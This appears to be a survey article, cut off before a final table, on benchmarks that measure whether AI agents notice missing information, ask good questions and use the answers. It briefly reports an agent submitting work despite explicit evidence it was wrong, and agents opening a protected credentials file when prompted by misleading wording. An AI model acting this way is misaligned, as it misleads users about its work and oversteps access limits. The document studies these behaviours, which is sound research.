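# Measuring how AI agents handle missing information: noticing the gap, asking, question quality and use of the answer

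## Why is a single success rate not enough to judge how an agent handles missing information?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database, and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers mostly compare agents by success rate. They give every agent the same tasks, test the finished work automatically and report the share that passes. That works well as long as each task description contains everything the agent needs.

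Real tasks are often underspecified, which means that information needed to do what the user intends is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The user might forget a number, use a word with several meanings, or give two conflicting instructions. Each of these problems is a gap. An agent can close some gaps alone, for instance by searching a codebase for the file that needs changing. Other gaps concern what the user wants, and only the user can close them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) defines "selective escalation" as the ability to recognise such a gap during a task and take it to someone who knows more.

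Benchmarks for this ability usually take complete tasks and withhold some of the information. A second language model, the simulated user, normally has that information and answers the agent's questions. In HiL-Bench, the agent can call a tool named ask_human(). A model behind the tool compares each question with a list of the gaps that annotators planted in the task, which Trinh and colleagues call blockers, and returns either the recorded answer or the fixed reply "irrelevant question". *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser design for software tasks, in which the simulated user has the full text of a bug report or feature request and may answer anything the text covers.

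### Counting quick pit stops

One of the database requests in HiL-Bench requires a count of "quick pit stops" and gives no duration below which a stop is quick. Suppose the user means stops under 25 seconds. (That figure is invented, and so are the five agents below. Real HiL-Bench tasks also contain three to five blockers each, not one.)

One agent never notices the gap, takes "quick" to mean under 30 seconds, writes the query and returns a count. A second notes in its reasoning that the database doesn't define "quick", but settles on 30 seconds anyway and submits. A third notices the gap too, but asks whether the table should list drivers by surname and so learns nothing about the threshold. A fourth asks the right question and learns that the limit is 25 seconds, then runs the query it had already drafted with 30. All four return the same wrong number. A fifth agent notices nothing and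 asks nothing, but happens to assume 25 and returns the right number.

| What the agent does | Notices the gap | Asks | Question concerns the threshold | Applies the answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 30 seconds without a second thought | no | no | – | – | wrong |
| Remarks on the gap, then assumes 30 | yes | no | – | – | wrong |
| Asks about the order of the drivers | yes | yes | no | – | wrong |
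| Learns the limit and keeps its old query | yes | yes | yes | no | wrong |
| Assumes 25 without a second thought | no | no | – | – | right |

A success rate reduces this table to four failures and one success, but the failures need different fixes. Training an agent to spot gaps won't help one that already writes in its notes that "quick" is undefined. A prompt that encourages questions might help that agent, but the one that asked about surnames would probably just ask more questions like that.

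The lucky guess is the more awkward case, because the agent that made it scores higher than the one that asked the right question and then made a mistake. Yet the lucky agent behaved exactly like the agent that assumed 30, except that it picked a different number. Trinh and colleagues' main complaint about existing benchmarks is that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that would have asked. They try to keep guessable values out of their own tasks, so they reject common engineering defaults such as port 8080. In another study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder, an open-weight coding model, filled gaps from its internal knowledge when it had no one to ask, and they warn that correct assumptions may inflate its score.

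Agents can sometimes fill in missing information correctly without asking. A developer who assumes port 8080 is usually right to do so, and a colleague who checked every such detail would be tiresome. But an agent that succeeds without asking may have inferred the value sensibly or guessed it by chance. Telling these apart requires knowing what information the task and its surroundings made available, which a success rate doesn't record.

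### Two reference conditions

A wrong count may also mean that the agent is bad at writing database queries. To rule this out, researchers run the same task with nothing withheld. This full-information condition shows how well the agent does when it has all the information it needs. In the no-question condition, the agent gets the underspecified task and has no one to ask, which shows how well it does by exploring and guessing. The condition of interest lies between these two, with information missing but a simulated user available to answer questions.

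Success rates in HiL-Bench fall steeply when information is missing. Trinh and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three runs (pass@3). On database tasks with full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex 86.0%. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask for missing information, they solved 39.3% and 5.3%. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when four frontier models were given planning problems such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The models' initial plans were infeasible on 58–98% of tasks with information missing, against 5–28% with all the facts supplied.

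The comparison is valid only if the reference run uses the same set-up. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context and runs its tool calls, and either part can change the result. *AM-Bench* (2026) therefore compares each combination of model and harness on underspecified tasks with the same combination given complete information.

With both references in place, a researcher knows how much success the agent lost to missing information, but not where it was lost. On the HiL-Bench database tasks, two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, had similar success rates of 33% and 29%, yet they asked questions very differently. GLM-5.1 resolved more of the recorded blockers (55% against 43%), but only 21% of its questions concerned one, compared with 65% of Kimi K2.6's. A person answering the questions would quickly notice the difference.

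A single success rate is even coarser when tasks have several gaps. A HiL-Bench task contains 3.8 blockers on average, and by design an agent must resolve all of them to pass. On a task with four blockers, an agent that resolves three therefore scores zero, the same as an agent that resolves none.

### The four stages

The pit-stop agents fail at four different points, and these give the stages that the metrics in this field try to separate.

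Noticing means recognising that the task lacks something the agent cannot find or safely infer. The evidence for this has to come from the agent's written reasoning, or from its answer when asked directly whether the task has all the information it needs, rather than from the final product. The test also has to include tasks with nothing missing, because an agent that calls every request unclear would get a perfect score on a test made only of unclear ones.

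Asking, the stage after noticing the gap, is the easiest to observe because the run record shows whether the agent put a question to the user. The simplest measure is the ask rate, the share of runs with at least one question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports ask rates for three models, each run for 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks with a question tool available. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A low ask rate alone does not show whether the agent missed the gap or noticed it and continued without asking.

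Question quality means whether a question asks about the missing information. To judge it, researchers need to record what is missing before the run and compare each question with that record. Without the record, the question about drivers' surnames looks sensible. Tang and colleagues show how poorly agents can target their questions. They planted facts that change the best plan alongside similarly worded facts that do not, and their agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not.

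An agent has used the answer if its finished work reflects what the user said. Evaluators can check this by comparing the two in runs where the agent received a helpful answer, for example by looking for 25 seconds in the final query. The full-information run matters here too, because an agent that puts in 25 seconds and then joins the wrong tables has used the answer and failed for another reason. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a case where the agent did not use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder asked where the faulty code was, received the file locations, and then searched the codebase anyway, finding the same locations. Its success rate was slightly lower on tasks where it had obtained the locations (52.4%) than on the rest (55.4%), although the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks.

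A little arithmetic shows why stage scores can differ so much behind one success rate. Take a task with a single gap, and an agent that cannot guess the value and asks only about what it notices. Its chance of success is

P(success) = P(notices) × P(asks, having noticed) × P(question on target, having asked) × P(uses the answer, having received it) × P(completes the rest of the task)

For simplicity, this example sets the last factor to 1. An agent that notices 30% of gaps, asks about 90% of those, asks for the missing information in 95% of its questions and uses 95% of the answers succeeds on about 24% of tasks. An agent that notices 90% of gaps but asks for the missing information in only 32% of its questions, with the other two rates unchanged, succeeds on about 25%. Doubling the noticing rate would roughly double the first agent's success rate, but noticing every gap would raise the second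 agent's only to about 27%.

Real agents can skip steps in the chain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed that Claude Haiku 3.5, when told to interact, followed a fixed template of three questions whatever the task was, so an agent can ask a relevant question out of habit, without recognizing that information is missing.

### From three stages to four

Splitting the problem into separate tasks predates coding agents. It comes from research on question answering, where a system can ask a clarifying question to settle which reading of an ambiguous factual question the user has in mind. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced CAmbigNQ, a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question, and defined three tasks in sequence: detecting the ambiguity, generating the clarifying question and answering based on the user's choice.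 Each task has its own F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the output is right) and recall (how much of the right output appears). The reported scores were 61.3 for detection, 25.1 for the options offered in the clarifying question and 40.5 for the final answers. The best version of the pipeline scored 27.3 when run from start to finish.

Two of its findings anticipate the later work on agents. First, errors at one stage carried over into later ones. With a detector that caught only 24.1% of the ambiguous questions, the end-to-end score fell to about 13 or lower. Second, the answering model tended to give the same answer whichever option the user picked. In one test, the clarifying questions offered 3.7 options on average, but the model produced only 2.5 distinct answers. This resembles the later case of the agent that learns the limit but keeps its old query.

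*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) separates the task into deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and responding to the reply. The version published in 2025 gives the example "Who won the US Open?", to which a system might answer Novak Djokovic when the user meant the women's singles. Zhang and Choi argue that a system should decide whether to ask by estimating how much its answer would improve, not just by judging whether the input is ambiguous, because many ambiguous sentences have one dominant reading ("She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia).

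They also saw that the steps are hard to measure together, because a system can respond well to a clarification only if the clarification is good. They therefore fixed the middle step by having a separate model, with access to all the possible readings, write the clarifying questions and answers. This let them test the decision to ask and the use of the reply separately. In this setup, GPT-3's accuracy on a sample of natural questions rose from 51.8% to 61.8% with a clarification, close to its 62.0% when the question was unambiguous from the start.

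*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of ambiguities with about 12,000 queries, but scored only two tasks. The first was to say whether a query was ambiguous, and ChatGPT, the best of the five models tested, averaged 54% accuracy. The second was to write a clarifying question, and human raters judged about half of ChatGPT's questions helpful. The paper also sorted 400 unhelpful questions by what was wrong with them, which is probably its more lasting contribution. Some addressed the wrong aspect of the query, some were too vague to answer, some requested what the user had already said, and some outputs contained no proper question. *CLAMBER* does not test what a model does with the reply.

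Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied the three-way split to coding agents. They shortened 500 real software issues to remove important details, then tested whether agents can use interaction to solve the task, whether they detect that a description is incomplete, and whether their questions elicit the missing details. To test the first, they made interaction compulsory, so that an agent's reluctance to ask would not hide its ability to use an answer. To test detection, they gave the agent either the full or the shortened issue and recorded whether it asked questions. An agent that notices the gap but proceeds without asking is therefore counted as not having detected it.

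Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give a reason to measure noticing and asking separately. They gave ten models the same 1,000 factual questions twice, once to answer and once to judge whether each was ambiguous. Most models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge, but when given the questions to answer, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct labels came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The models are also old by now (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), and none of them was working as an agent. Trinh and colleagues found a comparable pattern in a small sample of agent runs. Of 20 database runs in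 which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up with ask_human() available, it submitted work in 8 despite explicit evidence that the work was wrong.

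## How does a benchmark establish that information is missing and that it matters?

Before researchers can score an agent on noticing a gap or asking about it, they have to show that the agent cannot get the missing information from the task description or the available files, databases and tools, and that the result depends on that information. The shade of a spreadsheet header matters if the tests check for one exact colour code, but not if they accept any blue. Four benchmarks establish these two things in different ways, which limits what readers can conclude from their scores for each stage.

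### Shortening whole tasks

Ambig-SWE starts from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Human annotators had removed reports with too little detail to act on, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the remaining ones as complete. They had GPT-4o summarise each report, telling it to convey the general problem but stay too abstract for a coding agent to solve it. A language model then compared each report with its summary and listed the facts missing from the summary.

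On average, the summaries retain about 18% of the words in the original and 9% of its named entities, and half of them retain no more than 3% of the entities.

All six models solved more issues when they had more information, which is evidence that the lost details matter across the set as a whole. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test the dropped facts one by one, so a given summary may still contain enough to fix the bug. To widen the difference between the conditions, they also gave the models in the full-information runs the developers' discussion of each issue, besides the original report. The fall in success therefore partly reflects the loss of that discussion.

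### Cutting single details and running agents

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes one or two details at a time from existing tasks, then runs agents to see whether the loss matters. The tasks come from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software firm), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) and MCP-Atlas (work with external tools).

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, splits each complete prompt into small segments and gives every segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates how badly the task fails with a wrong value, and guessability estimates whether an agent could recover the right one. Together they give a ranking:

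priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 because the agent has to be told what it is. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores at most 0.5, and an obvious default scores 0 no matter how critical it is. The model then rewrites the prompt without the chosen segments. The pipeline can also replace a segment with vague or generic wording, but the released variants all use deletion.

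Both scores are only predictions, so agents then attempt each variant three times. Pu and colleagues record which checkpoints the agent has passed by the end of each run, and they label the variant by how many runs succeeded and how many different end states they produced.

| Label | Successful runs | Different end states |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | none | any number |
| Divergent | at least one | more than one |
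| Benign | at least one | one |
| New task | none | one |

The 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany divided into 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks and sample from the rest. The published set has 285 variants across all three sources, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. So in more than half of the variants, an agent completed the task at least once without the missing detail.

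As written, the definitions overlap, because every new task also meets the condition for outcome-critical. In a new task, the deletion leaves a complete but different request, as when Pu and colleagues' request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. If an agent assumes the same wrong threshold in all three runs and fails identically each time, the gap is clearly harmful, but the results follow the same pattern as a new task. Because the runs cannot separate the two cases, Gemini 3 Flash is used as an LLM judge. It reads the shortened prompt and the agents' final responses, and decides whether all of them reached the same answer and completed the task as now worded. The label therefore depends partly on a model's reading of the prompt, which the trials were meant to replace.

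Three runs is also a small sample. An agent that solves a variant in 20% of runs will fail all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the variant will then count as outcome-critical.

The labels also depend on which model is run. On the outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas, the five tested models solved roughly 6–14% without help. On those from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 26%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and benign variant from SWE-Bench Pro, as would be expected if the labels came from its own runs. For the other models, the "outcome-critical" label on SWE-Bench Pro variants is closer to a measure of how hard the task is for GPT-5.2 without the missing detail.

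### Planting gaps by hand

For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues instead had domain experts insert the blockers into code-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and database questions from the BIRD benchmark. The experts could change both the request and its surroundings, including the codebase, the descriptions of database columns and the business documents that the agent can consult. The resulting 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers.

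Of these blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a filter for "overcrowded" schools with no definition of overcrowding anywhere. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as "countries in the Middle East", where the list depends on who is asking. The remaining 22% are contradictions, for example a query for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

Reviewers reject a blocker if it fails any of seven criteria. It must be realistic, and it must grow out of the existing task rather than add a requirement that no engineer would think of. It must prevent correct completion. It must have one exact resolution. That resolution must be too hard to guess or find by trial and error, and it must not appear anywhere the agent can look. Resolving one blocker must not give away another. Human auditors apply these criteria over five or six rounds, after which the record for each blocker contains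 its description, its resolution and sample questions that would target it.

Trinh and colleagues also test each task by running models on it. Without the question tool, the reference models must pass at most 5% of the time, which shows that agents cannot get around the gaps. When every resolution is supplied, at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time, which shows that the gaps are the main obstacle.

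These checks apply to whole tasks, though, and each task has several blockers. A task would still pass the checks if an agent could easily guess the resolutions to three of its four blockers but never the fourth. The claim that each blocker matters therefore depends on the auditors' judgment. Testing it directly would require running the agent with all the resolutions but one, withholding each in turn.

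In another experiment, Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions on the database tasks but removed its access to the database and documents. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, because most of the gaps only become apparent once the agent has started work. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

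### Varying the kind of gap

The 48 tasks in *AM-Bench* come from two existing benchmarks of command-line and office work. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, for a total of 336 versions. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted these versions and the researchers reviewed them.

One task asks for the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request becomes "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." In the version with the goal missing, the request gives the file's location and some access rules but no deliverable. All versions keep the original scoring, so an agent that writes a sensible prose summary fails.

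This design shows that the effect of a gap depends on what kind of information is affected. With complete information, agents completed the task in 77% of runs and respected its constraints in 99%. Completion fell to 26% when the goal was ambiguous and 14% when it was missing. When constraints were missing, agents still completed the task in 78% of runs but respected the constraints in only 5%. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed this failure.

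The 5% figure for missing constraints needs careful interpretation, however, because some of the rewritten requests do more than omit a rule. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids access to protected material and warns that one tool "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". The constraint-missing version drops the ban and the warning, but it also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the protected file is following its instructions. The drafting guidelines permit such suggestions in other tasks too, so the 5% partly measures how readily agents follow a misleading one.

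Names for types of gap also mean different things in different benchmarks. HiL-Bench sorts gaps by what is wrong with the information, LHAW by what the information is for (goal, constraint, input or context), and *AM-Bench* by both. A constraint in LHAW is usually a threshold or method, such as whether to rank "top customers" by revenue or by number of orders, while in *AM-Bench* it is a permission or an access rule. The missing threshold for a quick pit stop would be a constraint in LHAW and probably part of the goal in *AM-Bench*.

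The results differ accordingly. In *AM-Bench*, missing constraints barely affected completion, whereas on MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues found that models with no user to ask solved only 31–37% of variants with a constraint removed. The models solved 75–92% of the few variants that lacked context, which in LHAW means jargon and background knowledge. In *AM-Bench*, context includes the input files and data sources, and removing it did nearly as much damage as removing the goal.

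### What each construction lets researchers count

| Benchmark | Complete counterpart | Record of the gap | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | original issue plus developer discussion | list of dropped facts | success across the whole set |
| LHAW | original prompt | deleted text and expected questions | three runs per variant |
| HiL-Bench | same task with resolutions supplied | each blocker and its exact resolution | pass rates per task, with and without resolutions |
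| *AM-Bench* | complete version | notes on each edit | matched runs on the complete version |

Including a complete version of an incomplete task lets researchers count false positives, meaning questions asked when nothing is missing, as in Ambig-SWE's detection test. In HiL-Bench, all the tasks on which agents can ask are incomplete, so researchers would not be able to identify an agent that asks for help on every task unless its questions also failed to target the missing information.

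HiL-Bench has the most precise record for judging how well a question targets the missing information, because each blocker has a single resolution. LHAW's deleted segments can be used in much the same way. The facts missing from an Ambig-SWE summary are harder to use because they include trivial details as well as the one line of code that explains the bug.

Only LHAW and HiL-Bench test individual incomplete tasks before including them. Ambig-SWE does not, so an agent that asks nothing about a shortened issue may have missed the gap, or it may have seen that it could manage without the detail. Silence is easier to interpret on LHAW's benign variants, because at least one agent has completed the task without asking.

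### Artificial gaps and natural ones

People rarely write incomplete requests by deleting parts of complete ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified, and found that the real issues contained more code, error messages, steps to reproduce the problem, links and half-finished thoughts. For example, one issue from the Django web framework names the functions and command-line flag involved. But some real issues contain as little detail as the summaries, such as a SymPy request whose entire content is that a certain function needs ASCII printing.

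The summaries are therefore vaguer than many natural issues, and more uniformly vague. This probably makes detection easier, because an agent could tell the two sets apart by style and length without working out what is missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not use the natural issues because they have no complete version, which is needed to get a reference score and to supply the simulated user's answers.

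Deleting a detail can also leave signs of the edit. In one of LHAW's examples, the instruction to centre the contents of a spreadsheet becomes "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which no user would write. Pu and colleagues found that agents handled vague wording worse than deletion. Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of office tasks when a vague phrase replaced the detail and 30% when the detail was deleted. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages confident wrong assumptions. If real users tend to be vague rather than omit details entirely, the published variants, which delete details, are the easier kind.

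HiL-Bench's annotators must not use placeholders or obvious gaps, and reviewers check that each task reads like a genuine ticket. The reviewers are judging plausibility, though, and real tickets with four independent, unguessable gaps may still be uncommon.

### Information left in the environment

A detail missing from the request may still be available elsewhere. LHAW changes only the prompt, so an agent can sometimes recover a deleted file name by looking in the folder. LHAW uses trials to identify some of these variants and labels them benign. Other deletions remove little information. One payroll prompt loses the instruction to calculate each employee's earnings but still mentions the attendance data, the salary rates and a column called "Total Earnings".

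Coding agents have more places to look for missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that strong models can reproduce an error and use the resulting trace to find what the summary left out. Qwen 3 Coder also made correct assumptions from prior knowledge. In an issue about two-digit years, it recalled the relevant internet standards, decided that the existing cutoff was wrong and wrote a correct fix without exploring much of the code.

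Trinh and colleagues go furthest to prevent this. Besides editing the codebase, they collapse its version history so that the agent cannot read the answer in an earlier commit. The drafting guidelines for *AM-Bench* require comparing tool names, descriptions, outputs and error messages with those in the complete version, but clues can remain. In a sales-report task that withholds which source is authoritative, the right tool is still called "task_read_primary_data".

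### How choosing tasks changes the reference score

Researchers want tasks that agents can do when nothing is missing, but choosing them by past success can exaggerate the effect of missing information. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 30% of its runs. It has a 66% chance of solving such a task at least once in three runs (1 − 0.7³). If researchers keep only the tasks it solved and use the same runs as the reference, its reference score is 100%. Three fresh runs on the same complete tasks would give about 66%, and the 34-point difference would look like the effect of missing information.

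LHAW's figures for MCP-Atlas show this pattern. Pu and colleagues kept tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three runs. Those three models have reference scores of 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used for selection, have 87% and 93%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models used for selection score between 88% and 96% on complete tasks, so those figures presumably come from fresh runs and are more trustworthy.

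Selection can also distort the score without a user. GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the incomplete SWE-Bench Pro variants without a user, the same as the share not labelled outcome-critical. If the same runs produced both the labels and the score, some of its failures were bad luck, and it would have solved a few more variants on a second try without asking. Part of its 22-point gain from having a user may therefore be better luck on the second run. However, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, against at most 12% for the other models, so the answers probably account for much of the gain.

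HiL-Bench keeps only tasks that models almost never pass without the missing information and that at least one model nearly always passes with it. Other models can still find these tasks hard. On the code-repair tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85% with full information, but the other three models in the main comparison reached only 67–69%. Those three would have failed about a third of the tasks even if they had asked every question perfectly.

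## How is noticing a gap measured?

Most tests of noticing measure whether an agent can tell incomplete tasks from complete ones. The agent receives an unlabeled mix of both. Researchers can't observe noticing directly, so they usually record whether the agent asks a question. Each task is either complete or incomplete, and the agent either asks or doesn't, so the results form a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

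| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Task is incomplete | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a missed gap |
| Task is complete | false positive (FP), a needless question | true negative (TN) |

Three figures summarise the table:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all tasks

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

The false positive rate is the share of complete tasks on which the agent asks, and the false negative rate is the share of incomplete tasks on which it doesn't. An agent that asks on every task never misses a gap but has a false positive rate of 1. If half the tasks are incomplete, its accuracy is 0.5, the same as that of an agent that never asks.

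*CLEAT* (2026), which introduces a way to train agents to clarify instructions, reports an ask rate and an accuracy for a mix of vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95% of all the instructions. Some competing methods had similar ask rates on vague instructions but quite different accuracy.

### Ambig-SWE's detection test

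Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents software issues, randomly choosing the original or shortened version of each. The agents could ask questions but didn't have to, and only the first three turns counted towards detection.

The researchers repeated the test with three prompts. The neutral prompt tells the agent to ask if something is unclear and otherwise carry on. The moderate prompt tells it to check carefully before starting, and lets it skip questions only if it is sure nothing is missing. The strong prompt adds that success depends on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities can matter.

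Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the false negative rate (missed gaps) and the false positive rate (needless questions).

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (44%, 8%) | 74% (42%, 10%) | 89% (18%, 3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (81%, 0%) | 84% (9%, 24%) | 76% (10%, 36%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (97%, 0%) | 57% (90%, 2%) | 63% (66%, 6%) |
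| Deepseek-v2 | 69% (31%, 30%) | 57% (83%, 8%) | 51% (94%, 4%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (57%, 46%) | 47% (9%, 95%) | 52% (6%, 93%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (100%, 0%) | 50% (100%, 0%) | 50% (100%, 0%) |

Encouraging an agent to ask questions can make it ask more often without making it better at telling incomplete tasks from complete ones. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case. With the neutral prompt, it asked on 43% of the shortened issues and 46% of the complete ones. With the strong prompt, it asked on 94% and 93%. Whether information was missing had almost no effect on whether it asked, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.5.

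The strong prompt reduced Claude Sonnet 4's missed gaps from 44% to 18% and its needless questions from 8% to 3%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate prompt, since the strong one led to more needless questions without reducing missed gaps. Deepseek-v2 got much worse with the strong prompt, asking on only 6% of shortened issues compared with 69% with the neutral prompt, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

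A detection score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt. The headline accuracies of 89% and 84% for the two Sonnet models come from different prompts, because each model is reported with whichever of the three prompts gave it the highest score. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 76%.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But *CONTRA* (2026), which tests coding agents built on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask still often miss necessary questions.

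### When most tasks are complete

About half of the issues in this test were incomplete. Users may well send a different mix, and accuracy depends heavily on it. If p is the share of tasks that are incomplete, then

accuracy = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are incomplete (an invented figure). Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would ask on 82 of the incomplete tasks and 27 of the 900 complete ones, making the right decision on 955 tasks in total. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate prompt would ask on 91 of the incomplete tasks but also on 216 of the complete ones, making the right decision on 775.

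| Agent | Reported accuracy, about 50% incomplete | Accuracy with 10% incomplete | Share of its asking that is warranted, with 10% incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong prompt | 0.89 | 0.96 | 75% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any prompt | 0.50 | 0.90 | never asks |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate prompt | 0.84 | 0.78 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong prompt | 0.52 | 0.16 | 10% |

Qwen 3 Coder now beats Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 12 points, although it still misses every gap. Even Claude Sonnet 4 would score slightly below Qwen 3 Coder with the neutral prompt (0.88).

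Publishing both error rates avoids this problem because readers can recompute the accuracy for their own mix of tasks. They can also weight the errors differently. Accuracy counts a needless question and a missed gap as equally bad, but a needless question might take a user a minute, while a missed gap might waste a day's work.

### What asking does not reveal

These tests infer noticing from asking, but some agents ask out of habit, and others notice a gap without asking about it. Qwen 3 Coder's false negative rate of 100%, for instance, doesn't prove that it never noticed a gap. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced it to ask questions before starting work, and it averaged six per issue. This shows that it could think of questions, but not what it would have noticed alone, because the prompt stated that details were missing.

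An agent that notices a gap may stop work without asking anything. In *AM-Bench*, the Codex harness running GLM-5.3 left the task unfinished but broke no rules in 112 runs where the goal was missing. It asked for clarification in 55 of them, so counting every unfinished run as a request for help would be wrong for the other 57.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running software infrastructure. It sorts runs in which the agent takes no action into clarification, refusal, deferment and empty output. These categories are more informative than a plain yes or no, because a refusal that names the missing detail is good evidence that the agent noticed the gap, while an empty output could be a crash.

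Vijayvargiya and colleagues give agents three turns to ask because, they say, models rarely recover if they fail to engage early. Yet they also credit the Claude Sonnet models with exploring the code first and then asking only about what they couldn't find. An agent that explored for more than three turns before asking would count as having missed the gap, so the test may penalise the more considerate approach.

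Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, show how much results can depend on when in a task the gap appears. They took situations from the middle of simulated household, science and shopping tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let models either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81% of its responses on household tasks, 37% on science tasks and 95% on shopping tasks.

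In household situations with equally meaningless task descriptions, the model acted 99.7% of the time when recent events suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% of the time when the next step was open. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway, so a low ask rate can understate how often the model notices a gap, even a very obvious one.

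### Asking the agent directly

Researchers can ask the agent directly whether a request is complete, so that the measurement doesn't depend on its willingness to ask questions. Su and Cardie did this with factual questions. Many of the models they tested called clear questions ambiguous, perhaps because being asked about ambiguity prompted them to look for it. GPT-4 made the opposite error, judging around 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. Direct judgments therefore also need separate error rates for clear and ambiguous questions.

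A model may also give the right label for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie took the questions that each model had correctly called ambiguous and used another model to sort its explanations by type of ambiguity. The models cited shared names, such as several characters called Ben Stone, more often than human annotators did. They cited scope much less often, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A stricter test would require the agent to name the missing information and would compare its answer with a record of the gap.

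Asking an agent directly whether information is missing tests whether it can recognise a gap when the researcher prompts it to look. A good score doesn't establish that the agent will notice a gap at work, where it has to raise the matter unprompted.

### Measuring uncertainty

Another approach has the agent rate its own uncertainty as it works. But an agent can be unsure because the request is unclear or because the work is hard, and usually only an unclear request calls for a question to the user. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating coding agents asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and describes this as well-calibrated uncertainty. Complex tasks may well be missing more information, but a system that asked whenever it found the work difficult would produce the same pattern.

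Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two sources. At every step, the agent first rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means the request has one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If the first rating is 0.5 or higher, its instructions require it to ask for clarification.

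One test used simulated shopping tasks (WebShop) and household tasks (ALFWorld), with 100 tasks for each combination of model and method. Half of the tasks had information removed from the request. Shopping requests lacked details such as colour or material, and household requests lacked an object or a destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked a question on an incomplete task, it received the original request and continued.

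Matsnev compared his method with two that use a single confidence rating, one of which keeps earlier ratings in the agent's history. The table below gives F1 scores averaged over five models. Precision is how often the task was incomplete when the agent asked, and recall is how often the agent asked when the task was incomplete. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical agent that asks on every task.

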